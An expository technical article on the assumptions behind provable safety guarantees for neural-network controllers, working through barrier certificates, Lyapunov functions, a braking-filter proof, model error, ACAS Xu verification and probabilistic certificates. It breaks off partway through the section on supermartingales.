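# Where the assumptions behind provable AI safety guarantees sit

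## What a safety proof for a learned controller says

A safety proof for a learned controller is a mathematical argument that a machine, such as a car, an aircraft or a power plant, never reaches a condition its designers have ruled out when it is controlled by a trained program, usually a neural network. Such proofs come from control theory and from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines. A car has infinitely many possible combinations of position and speed, and, as Platzer pointed out in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012), no finite set of tests could show that such a system is safe in all of them. A proof can cover them all, but it is about a mathematical model of the car, and it holds for the real car only as far as the model does. Some researchers want to extend the method to advanced AI by replacing the equations of motion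 with a world model, a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.

### The model and the specification

The state of a system, written x, is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are enough. The action u is what the controller sets, here the acceleration. The controller, called a policy in machine learning, is the rule π that turns a state into an action, u = π(x). In a learned controller, that rule is a neural network whose weights come from training.

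A dynamics model f gives the next state from the current state and action:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

Replacing the action with the controller's choice gives x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))), which depends only on the state. Engineers call this the closed loop, because the state determines the action and the action helps determine the next state. A starting state then fixes all the later ones, and this sequence of states is called a trajectory. Real cars do not move in steps. Platzer's survey also covers continuous models, which use differential equations, and hybrid models, in which the car moves continuously while its computer changes the acceleration at separate moments.

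The safety specification states mathematically which states are acceptable. In the simplest case, it defines a set of unsafe states, and the system is safe if no trajectory from a permitted starting state ever enters that set. A controller that looks only one step ahead cannot ensure this. In Platzer's example, a car following another brakes too late. It has not yet crashed when it starts to brake, but no acceleration within its physical limits can prevent the crash. A proof therefore needs a smaller set of states that excludes both crashes and states from which a crash is unavoidable, and must show that the closed loop never leaves this set.

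### Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

A certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state and whose properties, once someone has checked them, imply that the specification holds in the model. For safety the usual choice is a barrier certificate. The earliest work on it that Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) cite in their survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* is by Prajna and Jadbabaie, from 2004. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, require three things of the function B:

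- Start: B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state.
- Separation: B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- Step: B(f(x, π(x))) ≤ λB(x) at every state that is not unsafe, for some fixed λ between 0 and 1.

Induction over time steps shows that these conditions keep the system safe. At step 0 the system is in an initial state, so B(x(0)) ≤ 0. Suppose B(x(t)) ≤ 0 at some step t. Every unsafe state has a positive value, so x(t) is not unsafe, and the step condition gives B(x(t+1)) ≤ λB(x(t)). Since λ ≥ 0 and B(x(t)) ≤ 0, the right-hand side is at most zero, so B(x(t+1)) ≤ 0 too. The value therefore stays at or below zero at every step, and the system never enters the unsafe set.

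The conditions concern only single states and their immediate successors, and induction extends the guarantee to all future time, so nobody has to compute a trajectory. The argument uses the step condition only where B is zero or less. The braking example below imposes it only there, as does *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025), which works in continuous time and reverses the signs.

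In principle, every safe system has a barrier certificate. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) state in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* that a system stays safe under every admissible disturbance, meaning any allowed influence on the next state that the controller does not choose, if and only if a suitable barrier function exists. For a safe system, a function that is 0 at every state the system can reach and 1 everywhere else is enough, but writing it down requires knowing the reachable states, which was the original problem. In practice, people search among polynomials or neural networks of limited size, and as Samari and colleagues note, a failed search proves neither that the system is safe nor that it is unsafe. How far a search gets depends a good deal on the assumptions. Alavi and colleagues certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables using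 only queries to a simulator, but they assumed that the system is monotone, meaning that a larger state or input never leads to a smaller next state.

The certificate can itself be a neural network. Henzinger and colleagues describe the usual procedure. One program, the learner, trains a controller and a certificate together, and a second program, the verifier, checks the conditions. If a condition fails, the verifier returns a counterexample, which the learner adds to the training data before trying again. The proof depends only on the final, successful check, not on how the learner found the certificate.

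A Lyapunov function proves something else, namely that the system settles at a target state x*. A barrier certificate shows only that the system avoids the bad states. The Lyapunov function V is zero at x*, positive at every other state, and strictly smaller after each step, so that V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) whenever x is not x*. If V and the closed loop are continuous and trajectories stay within a closed and bounded region, V has to fall toward zero and the state has to approach x*. For the system x(t+1) = x(t)/2 the function V(x) = x² works, since every step divides it by four. A car that drives around a ring road forever may well have a barrier certificate against collisions, but it has no Lyapunov function for its garage. (Where the next state is random, supermartingales, functions whose expected value does not rise, take over these roles.)

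The conditions on a certificate have to hold at infinitely many states, but a computer can evaluate only finitely many. A common solution is to use a Lipschitz constant of a function g, which is an upper limit L on how fast its output can change as its input changes: |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all x and y. If L = 3, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3, so if a verifier computes a value of −0.5 at one point, the function must be negative everywhere within 0.1 of that point. Lv and colleagues assume that the dynamics, the controller and the certificate all have Lipschitz constants, and that the state space is closed and bounded.

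### A car that brakes in time

*Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) gives a proof for automated driving that is small enough to follow in full. It divides the car's decision software into a nominal controller and a safety controller. The nominal controller does the driving and may be any algorithm, including a learned one. The safety controller checks each acceleration the nominal controller requests and either passes it on or replaces it with full braking. Researchers often call this kind of safety controller a filter or a shield.

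Let d be the gap to a stationary obstacle, v ≥ 0 the car's speed, and b the assumed braking deceleration. A car that brakes at b from speed v stops after v²/(2b), which is 25 m at v = 20 m/s (72 km/h) and b = 8 m/s². The filter brakes whenever d falls to v²/(2b) and otherwise does not override the learned controller. The specification requires a car at or past the obstacle to have zero speed, so stopping with the bumper just touching counts as safe. A designer who wants a margin can place the obstacle slightly nearer in the model.

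The first case is a filter that monitors the car continuously. The margin is m = d − v²/(2b). During braking, the gap d shrinks at rate v. The required distance v²/(2b) also shrinks at rate v, because its rate of change is v/b times that of the speed, which is −b. The margin therefore stays constant during braking. If a car that started with a margin of zero or more later had a negative margin, there would have been a last moment before that when the margin was zero, because the margin changes continuously. The filter would have been braking from that moment on, so the margin would have stayed at zero, which is a contradiction. So d ≥ v²/(2b) at all times, and a car whose gap is zero must have zero speed.

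After one second of braking from 25 m away, the car is moving at 12 m/s with 9 m left, and it needs 144/16 = 9 m to stop. After two seconds, it is moving at 4 m/s with 1 m left and needs 1 m. It stops at the obstacle half a second later.

A real filter decides at intervals. Let T be the longest time between two decisions and A the strongest acceleration the learned controller can request. In the worst case, the car accelerates at A for the whole interval before the filter can decide again. Selvaraj and colleagues' filter therefore allows a request only if the gap is at least the "minimal safe distance".

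msd(T) = vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b),

which is the distance covered during the interval plus the braking distance from the higher speed. With T = 0.1 s and A = 3 m/s², the braking point at 20 m/s moves from 25 m out to about 27.8 m. The proof is now an induction over intervals. It rests on a loop invariant, a property that each interval has to preserve, and the invariant is once more d ≥ v²/(2b). There are three things to show:

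- The invariant holds at the start. The model simply requires this, since no controller can save a car that begins too close.
- Each interval preserves it. If the gap was at least msd(T), then even full acceleration for time T leaves (v + AT)²/(2b), enough to brake from the highest speed the car can have reached. If the gap was smaller, the filter brakes and the margin stays constant until the car stops.
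- The invariant implies the specification, because d ≤ 0 together with d ≥ v²/(2b) leaves only v = 0.

These are the barrier conditions again, with B = v²/(2b) − d and λ = 0. Selvaraj and colleagues did the proof in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic, which covers programs that contain differential equations.

A variant in the same work shows that whether a rule can be proved safe depends on the exact wording of the model. The filter can be made less cautious by using the acceleration that the controller requests instead of the worst case A. But simply putting the request into the formula for msd(T) gives too small a gap when gentle braking would stop the car partway through an interval. At 1 m/s, with a request to brake at 2 m/s² and T = 1 s, the formula gives a gap of about 6 cm, but the car needs 25 cm. Selvaraj and colleagues found that this faulty rule can be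 proved safe if the model covers only the states at the end of intervals lasting exactly T, but not if it covers every moment of the interval.

### Why the network can stay a black box

The braking proof uses only one fact about the learned controller, that its requests lie within fixed limits. In the formal model, each request is nondeterministic, meaning that it can take any value within those limits, with no probabilities attached. The theorem holds for every sequence of such values, so it does not depend on why the network accelerates at a given moment or whether its training went well. Engineers can retrain the network without changing the proof, and a network with random weights would get the same guarantee. This is the main appeal of the method, because engineers can reason about the filter, which is a line of arithmetic, much more easily than about a network's weights.

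Another approach is to check the network in advance instead of using a filter. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) use the example of adaptive cruise control, with a car approaching another that drives at constant speed. They start with a control envelope, already proved safe, that defines which actions are permitted in each state. Full braking is always allowed, and other accelerations are allowed only under stated conditions. From the safety proof they derive a formula relating the network's inputs to its outputs. A neural network verifier then checks that the network's output lies inside the envelope at every state satisfying the proof's invariant. If it does, the envelope's guarantee also holds for the network, for a trip of any length. The verifier uses the network's weights in its calculation but needs no account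 of what the network has learned.

Henzinger and colleagues, by contrast, work without any access to the controller. Their runtime monitor, a program that runs alongside the system, predicts the region the system could reach in the next few moments and checks the certificate there.

Whichever route one takes, the guarantee covers only what the specification states. Teuber and colleagues observe that a controller that always brakes would also be safe. Whether the car gets anywhere depends on the controller's training.

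### If A1 to A7, then safe

The full result for the car is a conditional statement. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gives the general form: "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." For the car, ψ is zero speed at or past the obstacle, and φ consists of seven assumptions.

| Assumption | In the braking example | Who supplies it |
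|---|---|---|
| A1. Equations | Position and speed follow the equations of motion, the car never rolls backward, and full braking delivers b | Engineers who model the vehicle |
| A2. Noise | No slope, wind or wet road brings the deceleration below b | The same engineers, from measurements |
| A3. Smoothness | Not needed for the formulas above, but needed once an unknown function or a neural certificate enters the proof | Whoever states the Lipschitz constant |
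| A4. Sensing | The measured gap and speed are the true ones | Developers of sensors and perception software |
| A5. Timing | At most T passes between decisions, and the brakes respond at once | Suppliers of the computer and the brakes |
| A6. Arithmetic | The processor's result for msd(T) agrees with the formula over the real numbers | Suppliers of the processor and the compiler |
| A7. Specification | "Zero speed at or past the obstacle" captures what people mean by safe | Whoever commissions the system |

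The proof establishes the implication but none of the seven assumptions. Some of them are weaker than they look. For instance, b only has to be a lower limit on braking, because braking harder increases the margin. Others are easy to miss in the notation. Selvaraj and colleagues point out that the condition that speed is never negative excludes steep roads with little friction, where the car might roll back. They turn several of the assumptions into requirements on other parts of the car. The nominal controller has to keep its requests within the limits, the component that locates obstacles must never report one closer than v²/(2b), and the component that drives the brakes and motor has to carry out the chosen acceleration exactly. They admit that disturbances and delays in real vehicles make exact execution difficult.

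The example doesn't need the smoothness assumption because the algebra covers all states at once. The assumption is needed once part of the physics is unknown. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) contains a braking proof in which an unknown function f of the position x reduces the available deceleration. The shield keeps an upper bound on f(x) and raises it at the rate kv as the vehicle moves. The bound stays valid only if f changes by no more than k per meter, which the proof assumes by taking k to be a Lipschitz constant of f.

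If the obstacle is another car, the proof also needs assumptions about its driver. The safe-distance rule in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to a set of rules for automated driving, has four fixed parameters: the rear car's longest response time, its strongest acceleration, its strongest comfortable braking, and the front car's strongest emergency braking. The rear car's manufacturer cannot control the last of these. IEEE standard 2846-2022 partly addresses this problem with a minimum list of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behavior of other road users.

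Unlike the other six, the specification can't be checked against anything. Russell and colleagues explain that notions such as "desirable" have no separate formal definition, so nobody can prove that meeting the stated requirement leads to a desirable result. A specification also covers only the unsafe set written into it, so the old certificate may not cover a new obstacle that appears after deployment. Lv and colleagues devote their paper to repairing certificates for that case.

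The trust base of a guarantee is everything the guarantee relies on but does not prove. It includes all seven assumptions and the verifier, since an error in the verifier could lead it to accept a false theorem. Designers try to keep the trust base small and to write it down. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) reports that the soundness of KeYmaera X's proofs depends on a core of under 2,000 lines of code. The much larger body of code that searches for proofs is outside this core. A bug in the search may prevent KeYmaera X from finding a proof, but the core still checks whatever the search produces.

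After years of such effort, the proofs of the operating-system kernel seL4 reach down to the binary code, but they still rest on assumptions. Its developers list these as assembly code, boot code, the machine interface, the hardware and direct memory access by devices. An older account by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the proof, put the assembly code at about 600 lines. The compiler used to be on the list, but *What the Proofs Assume* explains that on supported processors an automatic tool now verifies its output. A kernel has one advantage over a car, because the correctness of software refers to a fixed and known machine model, whereas a robot or a vehicle operates in surroundings that its designer knows at best in part. Russell and colleagues regard this as perhaps the most salient difference between verifying ordinary software and verifying AI systems.

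## The equations that stand in for the physical system

In the braking example, the equations of motion (assumption A1) were a few lines of school physics. Most machines that people want to control with a neural network are harder to describe, and either an engineer approximates their equations or a program fits them to measurements. These equations form the dynamics model f, which appears in the step condition of every certificate. The verifier checks that condition using the same f, so it can detect a bad certificate but not an error in f itself.

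### Training against known equations

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, train a controller and a Lyapunov function together and then prove that the function is valid. They work in continuous time, where the Lyapunov function V has to have a negative rate of change along the motion instead of a smaller value after each step. Their procedure is a version of the loop between learner and verifier described earlier, with a verifier that they call the falsifier:

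1. The user supplies the equations f, a bounded region of states, some random states from that region, and a starting controller. The starting controller is a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard design based on a linear approximation of f near the target.
2. The learner computes a penalty at each sampled state, which is positive if V is negative there or if V is rising. It adds a penalty if V is not zero at the target. The average is called the Lyapunov risk, and gradient descent reduces it by adjusting V and the controller at the same time.
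3. A low average says nothing certain about the states between the samples. The falsifier therefore passes the negated conditions to dReal, a solver for formulas over the real numbers, which looks for any state where V is not positive or is not falling. The search leaves out a tiny ball around the target, where numerical errors would swamp the result.
4. Any counterexample joins the samples, and the learner starts again. dReal sometimes reports a near miss as a violation, which costs only an extra sample. If it reports that no violation exists, then none exists.
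5. The loop ends with a controller, a function V and a region of attraction, which is a set of the form V(x) ≤ c inside the checked region. A system that starts in this set stays in it and settles at the target.

The last item is the one that matters for safety because, as Chang and colleagues point out, the Lyapunov conditions alone allow a system to stray far before it comes back.

They tried the method on an inverted pendulum, a vehicle following a path, a hovering ducted fan and a two-link balancing robot. The regions of attraction were 300% to 600% larger than those of the LQR controllers. Learning took more than 200 times as long for the robot, which has four state variables, as for the pendulum, which has two. For the fan and the robot, they had to relax the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal. Several later methods use the same loop, according to *PolarNet* (2026),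 which proposes a new network design for Lyapunov functions.

The learner uses the equations f to compute the risk, and dReal uses them to look for violations. Neither step tests a real pendulum, so a counterexample is a state where V fails for the equations. If the equations describe the pendulum wrongly, the loop still ends with a correct proof about the equations.

### How much error a certificate can absorb

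A certificate can tolerate a wrong model if it has something to spare. Suppose the model gives f(x) as the next state under the trained controller, and the real system goes to a state y that is at most e away from f(x). Let L be a Lipschitz constant of V. Then V(y) and V(f(x)) differ by at most Le, so

V(y) ≤ V(f(x)) + Le.

If the verifier has shown that V(f(x)) < V(x) − Le, then V(y) < V(x), so V falls in the real system too. The certificate therefore has to fall by more than Le at every step in the model. The same argument works for a barrier certificate. If B(f(x)) ≤ −Le wherever B(x) ≤ 0, then B(y) ≤ 0.

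The required decrease in V is impossible close to the target, because V is already near zero there. For the earlier system x(t+1) = x(t)/2, with V(x) = |x| and L = 1, each step lowers V by |x|/2, which exceeds e only where |x| > 2e. With e = 0.01, the certificate works for states more than 0.02 from the target. A better proof would not help, because the real system could be x(t+1) = x(t)/2 + 0.01, which settles at 0.02 rather than zero.

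The number e measures the difference between the model and the real machine, so nobody can calculate it from f alone. It has to be valid at every state the system can visit.

### Fitting the model to data

In *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022), Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues extend the loop to systems whose equations they treat as unknown. They first train a network φ on samples of states and actions to predict the state's rate of change. Then they run the loop with φ in place of f and require V to fall faster than β. If the steepness of V is at most M and φ is wrong by less than β/M everywhere, the real rate of change of V is less than −β + β = 0.

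The bound on the error of φ has three parts. Suppose every state-action pair lies within a distance δ of some sample.

- Between the pair and the nearest sample, the true rate of change varies by at most K_f δ, where K_f is a Lipschitz constant of the true system.
- At the sample, the network is wrong by at most α, which they measure.
- Between the sample and the pair, the network's own output varies by at most K_φ δ.

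So e = K_f δ + α + K_φ δ. For the path-following vehicle, they report K_f below 45, K_φ = 108, δ = 0.0001 and α = 0.007, which gives e ≈ 0.022. With M = 4.43 the product Me is about 0.099, just under their β of 0.1. The small δ is demanding. Samples spread evenly over all states and actions would have to number about five trillion, because each one covers a ball of radius 0.0001 in a region with a volume of about 20. (Strictly speaking, the proof needs samples only near the actions that the finished controller takes.)

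A program computes K_φ from the network's weights, but K_f is a property of the unknown system, and Zhou and colleagues assume it is known. In their experiments they calculated it from the derivatives of the true equations, which they had because the "unknown" systems were textbook examples, simulated without noise. They also assume that the linear approximation near the target is known, and use it to cover the small ball where V cannot fall fast enough. They checked the three finished certificates against the true equations and all were valid, which is good evidence that the argument works when K_f is right. Someone with a real machine and no equations would have to get K_f some other way, and they leave noisy measurements and real hardware to future work.

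*Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) needs no K_f because it assumes more about the form of the equations. It assumes that the rate of change of the state is AZ(x, u), where Z is a known list of functions and A is an unknown matrix of coefficients. For a pendulum, Z contains the angle, the angular velocity, the sine of the angle and the torque. If the data are varied enough and free of noise, linear algebra recovers A exactly, so e is zero.

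With noise, many matrices fit the data, and Hu and colleagues require V to fall for all of them. Their condition adds two penalties to the predicted rate of change of V. One grows with the steepness of V and the assumed noise, and the other grows where the data determine the coefficients poorly. Because these penalties vary with the state, they are more refined than a single e for all states. All four functions on the pendulum's list are zero at the target, so the model's error vanishes there and the guarantee can extend to the target. dReal does not check a small ball around the target, so Hu and colleagues rely on a separate calculation there. It uses the largest curvature found at densely sampled points, which is an estimate and could be too low.

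Certifying the pendulum required only 50 samples, with an error of at most 0.01 in each measured rate of change. More data made the proof harder, because the assumed bound covers the total noise in the data set, which grows with the number of samples. The largest data set for which the pendulum could still be certified had 1,000 samples.

In this method, the model error comes from two assumptions, the noise bound and the list of functions. Hu and colleagues write that data collection is the only step that involves the physical system, and conclude that the coefficients are the only source of uncertainty. This conclusion holds if the list includes every function needed to describe the system, even if it also includes superfluous ones. But if a real pendulum has a kind of friction that no function on the list can describe, every candidate matrix A is wrong, and a certificate that covers all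 the candidates does not cover the real pendulum.

Samari and colleagues consider the mismatch between a fitted model and the true system hard to quantify in general, and think this approach suits mainly linear systems and some special classes of nonlinear ones. Their survey concentrates on direct methods, which produce a certificate from data without fitting a model. These methods also have to account for behavior that does not appear in the data, so they need assumptions of their own.

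### Brakes that deliver half

The braking example shows what happens when a parameter is wrong and the designer has left no margin. The designer assumed a braking deceleration of b = 8 m/s². Suppose the brakes deliver only 4 m/s² on a wet road.

At 20 m/s, the filter starts to brake 25 m from the obstacle, as certified. One second later, the car is moving at 16 m/s with 7 m left, whereas the model predicts 12 m/s with 9 m left. Because the car decelerates at 4 m/s², the square of its speed falls by 2 × 4 × 25 = 200 over the 25 m, from 400 to 200. It hits the obstacle at √200 ≈ 14 m/s, about 51 km/h.

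Every step of the proof was correct, but it showed that the margin d − v²/(2b) stays constant while the car slows down at b, which this car did not do. The required distance computed by the filter shrank only half as fast as the gap, so the margin dropped by half a meter for every meter traveled, from zero to −12.5 m at the obstacle. The certificate could not absorb any of this drop because, in the model, full braking only keeps the margin exactly constant.

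The repair is simple if someone knows the true range. With b = 4 in the formula, the same proof works, but the filter brakes at 50 m even on dry roads. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) applies the same idea to neural certificates. Its training procedure samples combinations of states and parameter values so that the Lyapunov conditions cover a range of parameters. The controller also depends on the parameter, which could make it less cautious than a worst-case design, but then something has to measure the parameter while the system runs. In both cases, a person still has to specify the range.

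### Variables the model leaves out

If the equation has the right form but the value of b is wrong, changing that value can correct the error, but if the model lacks a variable, there may be no number that corrects it.

Suppose the brakes do deliver 8 m/s², but only half a second after the command. At 20 m/s, the car covers 10 m before it begins to slow down, and it hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 8 × 15) ≈ 12.6 m/s. No positive value of b makes up for the delay at every speed. The car needs 35 m to stop from 20 m/s, which the formula v²/(2b) gives for b ≈ 5.7. From 5 m/s it needs about 4.1 m, which requires b ≈ 3.1, and the required b approaches zero as the speed does. The model needs a new term for the delay, or a new state variable such as brake pressure.

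In a model fitted to data, a missing variable is harder to spot. If brakes weaken when hot and the state does not include their temperature, the same gap, speed and command lead to different next states on different days. Because identical inputs can have different outputs, there is no function f(x, u) for a network to learn, and therefore no Lipschitz constant. The experiments of Zhou and colleagues and of Hu and colleagues could not run into this problem because their data came from simulated equations with a complete state.

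Motor limits are easier to include. If a proof relies on more torque than the motor can produce, the system can't achieve the certified behavior. Both groups design the controller to prevent this. Its last operation restricts the output to a fixed interval, which they match to the motor's limits, so the verifier never has to check an action the motor can't perform.

Other agents, such as drivers and pilots, are the hardest to model because their next move depends on intentions that no sensor measures. A model can give them some simple fixed behavior, or it can allow them to do anything within stated limits, as the safe-distance rule for cars does with the braking of the car in front.

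### ACAS Xu: proofs about networks and collisions between aircraft

The best-known proof that left out the physical system altogether concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it advises the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly (1.5 degrees per second) or strongly (3 degrees per second), or reports that it is clear of conflict. The advice originally came from a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft hardware had enough memory for it. In a prototype, researchers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes.

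*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested ten properties of these networks with a solver built for the purpose. Each property links a range of inputs to an output. For example, if the intruder (the other aircraft) is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. Six properties held on every network tested, including two that each covered 42 networks. A seventh held on 41 networks, but the solver ran out of time on the remaining four. It also ran out of time on an eighth property, which was tested on a single network. The last two properties failed. One failed on 35 networks, but the behavior turned out to be acceptable. The other failure exposed an input where a network was inconsistent with the lookup table.

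These proofs cover single outputs of a network and include no equations for the flight of either aircraft. Katz and colleagues acknowledge this and leave for future work the question of whether following the network's advice avoids collisions.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, connected the networks in a closed loop with a model of two aircraft. They made the model as favorable as they could, with perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, constant speeds, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. The unsafe states are those where the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. Bak and Tran divided these states into about 1.27 million pieces and worked backward from each, one second at a time, to find which earlier states and advice could have led there. If a chain reaches back to a separation of more than 60,760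 feet, where the system is not yet active, then the aircraft can reach an unsafe state from a permitted start.

To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. They then replayed any collision they found on the original networks without rounding. It usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also happened without rounding. In one encounter, the networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft they control is too slow to get out of the way. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turn it back into that path.

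Bak and Tran also proved safety for a narrower range of conditions. If the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the system with rounding has no collisions in the model, which checks the distance once a second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, they found a collision when using the original networks.

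The favorable assumptions limit the proof for fast aircraft, which does not cover an intruder that turns. A collision with a straight-flying intruder is still a real defect, because an intruder may well fly straight. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025) lists the habit of verifying models instead of systems among the field's main problems, and argues that a system is safe only if all its components and their interactions are. ACAS Xu supports this argument, but it also shows that analyzing the whole loop can be feasible, at least with simple flight equations and small networks.

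### Widening the model until it covers the machine

Engineers can address much of the gap between the equations and the physical system by using a sound over-approximation, a model that allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. The model does not have to be accurate, because any guarantee that holds for all of its behavior also holds for the real system.

*Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (Kumar, Anand and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot arm that learns movements from human demonstrations. The arm's motors cancel most of its own dynamics, so its tip accelerates roughly as commanded. The model combines all deviations from this relation into one disturbance term, which can take any value between −w and w at any moment. The term covers outside forces, measurement errors, the effects of working in discrete time, and motors that do not deliver exactly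 the requested torque. The set of permitted commands accounts for the motors' limits. From this widened model, a program computes a backup controller that reaches the goal and avoids the obstacles for any disturbance within the bounds. This controller takes over when the learned movement becomes unsafe. The method also ran on a real arm. The user has to supply the value of w as an input to the program.

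Engineers can find such a value through conformance testing. They record runs of the real machine and check, step by step, whether each observed state lies in the set that the model allows. If one falls outside, they widen the model to include it and redo the proof. For the car, they would run braking tests on wet roads, with worn tires and a full load, and set b somewhat below the lowest deceleration measured. The tests can also reveal some effects that nobody thought of, because engineers can detect a mismatch without knowing its cause.

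But widening has a limit, because the proof has to hold for everything the model allows. With the delayed brakes, the measured deceleration is zero for the first half second after the command, so an engineer who only widens the range of b has to extend it down to zero. The model then covers the real car, but it also allows a car that never slows down, and no braking distance is enough for that. To get a useful proof, the engineer has to add the delay to the equations.

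A finite set of tests can refute a model by producing an observation outside the set it allows, but cannot show that the model is wide enough to cover untested conditions. Bak and Tran's work illustrates how much large numbers of tests can miss, although they were looking for collisions rather than errors in a model. They simulated 1.5 million random encounters, the number used in an earlier evaluation of the system, and repeated this 100 times. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 collisions on average, so the tests did reveal a problem. But across all 150 million runs, the aircraft steered by the networks was never flying faster than 452 feet per second when a collision occurred. The backward search found a collision in which it was flying at 882 feet per second, so using the tests to decide where the system was safe would have given the wrong boundary.

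When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the tests did worse, averaging 0.07 collisions per batch. That is about seven collisions in 100 batches, so at least 90 of the batches had none. To turn a collision-free record into a bound that holds everywhere, engineers must assume either that the machine's behavior changes at a limited rate between the tested conditions or that the tests are a random sample of the conditions it will meet in use.

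## Determinism, noise and how long the guarantee lasts

Engineers who widen a model until it covers the real machine have to decide whether to ignore what the equations leave out, put a limit on it or assign it probabilities. In the braking example, assumption A2 covered this by ruling out any slope, wind or wet road that would bring the deceleration below b. The choice determines whether a proof gives certainty or only a probability, and how long that guarantee lasts.

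### Four assumptions about disturbances

Suppose a controller steers a vehicle back toward the middle of its lane. Let x be the vehicle's position in meters from the middle, negative on the left. At each step the controller halves x and a disturbance shifts the vehicle by d(t), so x(t+1) = x(t)/2 + d(t). The vehicle is safe while x lies between −1 and 1.

| Assumption | In the lane example | What a proof can give | What defeats it |
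|---|---|---|---|
| None (deterministic) | d = 0 | Safety at every step, forever | Any disturbance, unless the certificate has slack |
| Bounded worst case | d is never larger than 0.4 in either direction | Safety forever, for every sequence of disturbances | A disturbance beyond the bound |
| Random, known distribution | d is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.2 | A probability of staying safe, usually for a limited time | Wrong probabilities, or disturbances that persist |
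| Nondeterministic | The next position is anywhere from x/2 − 0.4 to x/2 + 0.1 | Safety forever, for every permitted outcome | An outcome outside the set |

Under the bounded assumption, a vehicle inside the lane is at most 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 m from the middle after the next step, so it never leaves, even if an opponent picks the disturbances. The deviation they cause grows only in proportion to their bound, as it did with the model error e for the same equation in the previous section. Control theorists call this property input-to-state stability. In *Input-to-State Stability in Probability*, Culbertson, Cosner and colleagues (2023) note that its guarantees hold only relative to the worst-case bound, and they extend it to random disturbances that have no bound.

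Nondeterminism generalizes the bounded assumption by letting the set of possible outcomes have any shape and change with the state. The braking proof treated the learned controller's requests as nondeterministic, and modelers often treat people's actions the same way because nobody knows their probabilities.

Reasoning with probabilities can give a guarantee where worst-case reasoning gives none. Suppose each step multiplies a deviation x > 0 by either 0.5 or 1.2. In the worst case, the factor is always 1.2 and x grows without limit. But if the two factors are equally likely and independent from step to step, x shrinks by 15% per step on average, and a deviation that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 8,000 chance of ever reaching 20. The certificate that proves this appears below.

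### A valid certificate with no slack

A robot stands x millimeters from a drop and holds its position, so x(t+1) = x(t). The safe states are x ≥ 0. The function B(x) = −x is a valid barrier certificate because it is at most zero at every safe state, is positive beyond the edge, and never increases over time.

If vibration moves the robot 1 mm toward or away from the drop at each step, with equal probability, a robot at the edge has a 50% chance of falling at the next step. A robot that starts 10 mm from the edge has a 73% chance of falling within 1,000 steps. From any distance, the robot eventually falls with probability one, and weaker vibration only delays the fall.

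The vehicle in its lane also has a valid certificate, B(x) = |x| − 1. From the edge of the lane, however, the controller brings B down to −0.5 in one step, so the vehicle could absorb half a meter of disturbance. A verifier that checks only the deterministic conditions accepts both certificates, although only the vehicle can tolerate noise. Requiring a margin at each step, as in the previous section, solves the problem if the noise is bounded. Normally distributed noise is unbounded and will eventually exceed any margin, so the proof has to use probabilities.

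### Supermartingales and Ville's inequality

A supermartingale is a sequence of random numbers whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never higher than the current value. A gambler's money in a fair or unfavorable game is the standard example. A supermartingale certificate is a function V of the state with four properties:

- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
- V(x) ≤ 1 at every initial state.
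- V(x) ≥ β at every unsafe state, for some number β > 1.
- The expected value of V at the next state is at most V(x), at every state that is not unsafe.

By Ville's inequality, a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at W₀ has a probability of at most W₀/λ of ever exceeding λ. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) uses the inequality in this form.

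To see why, let p be the probability that V reaches β within N steps, and stop the process when it does. V's expected value does not increase from step to step, even with this stopping rule, so at step N it is still at most 1. But V is at least β on the stopped runs and at least zero on the others, so its expected value is at least pβ. Therefore pβ ≤ 1, which gives p ≤ 1/β. This holds for every N, so the bound covers all future time. The system can't become unsafe without V reaching β, so it stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − 1/β. A 95% guarantee needs β = 20.

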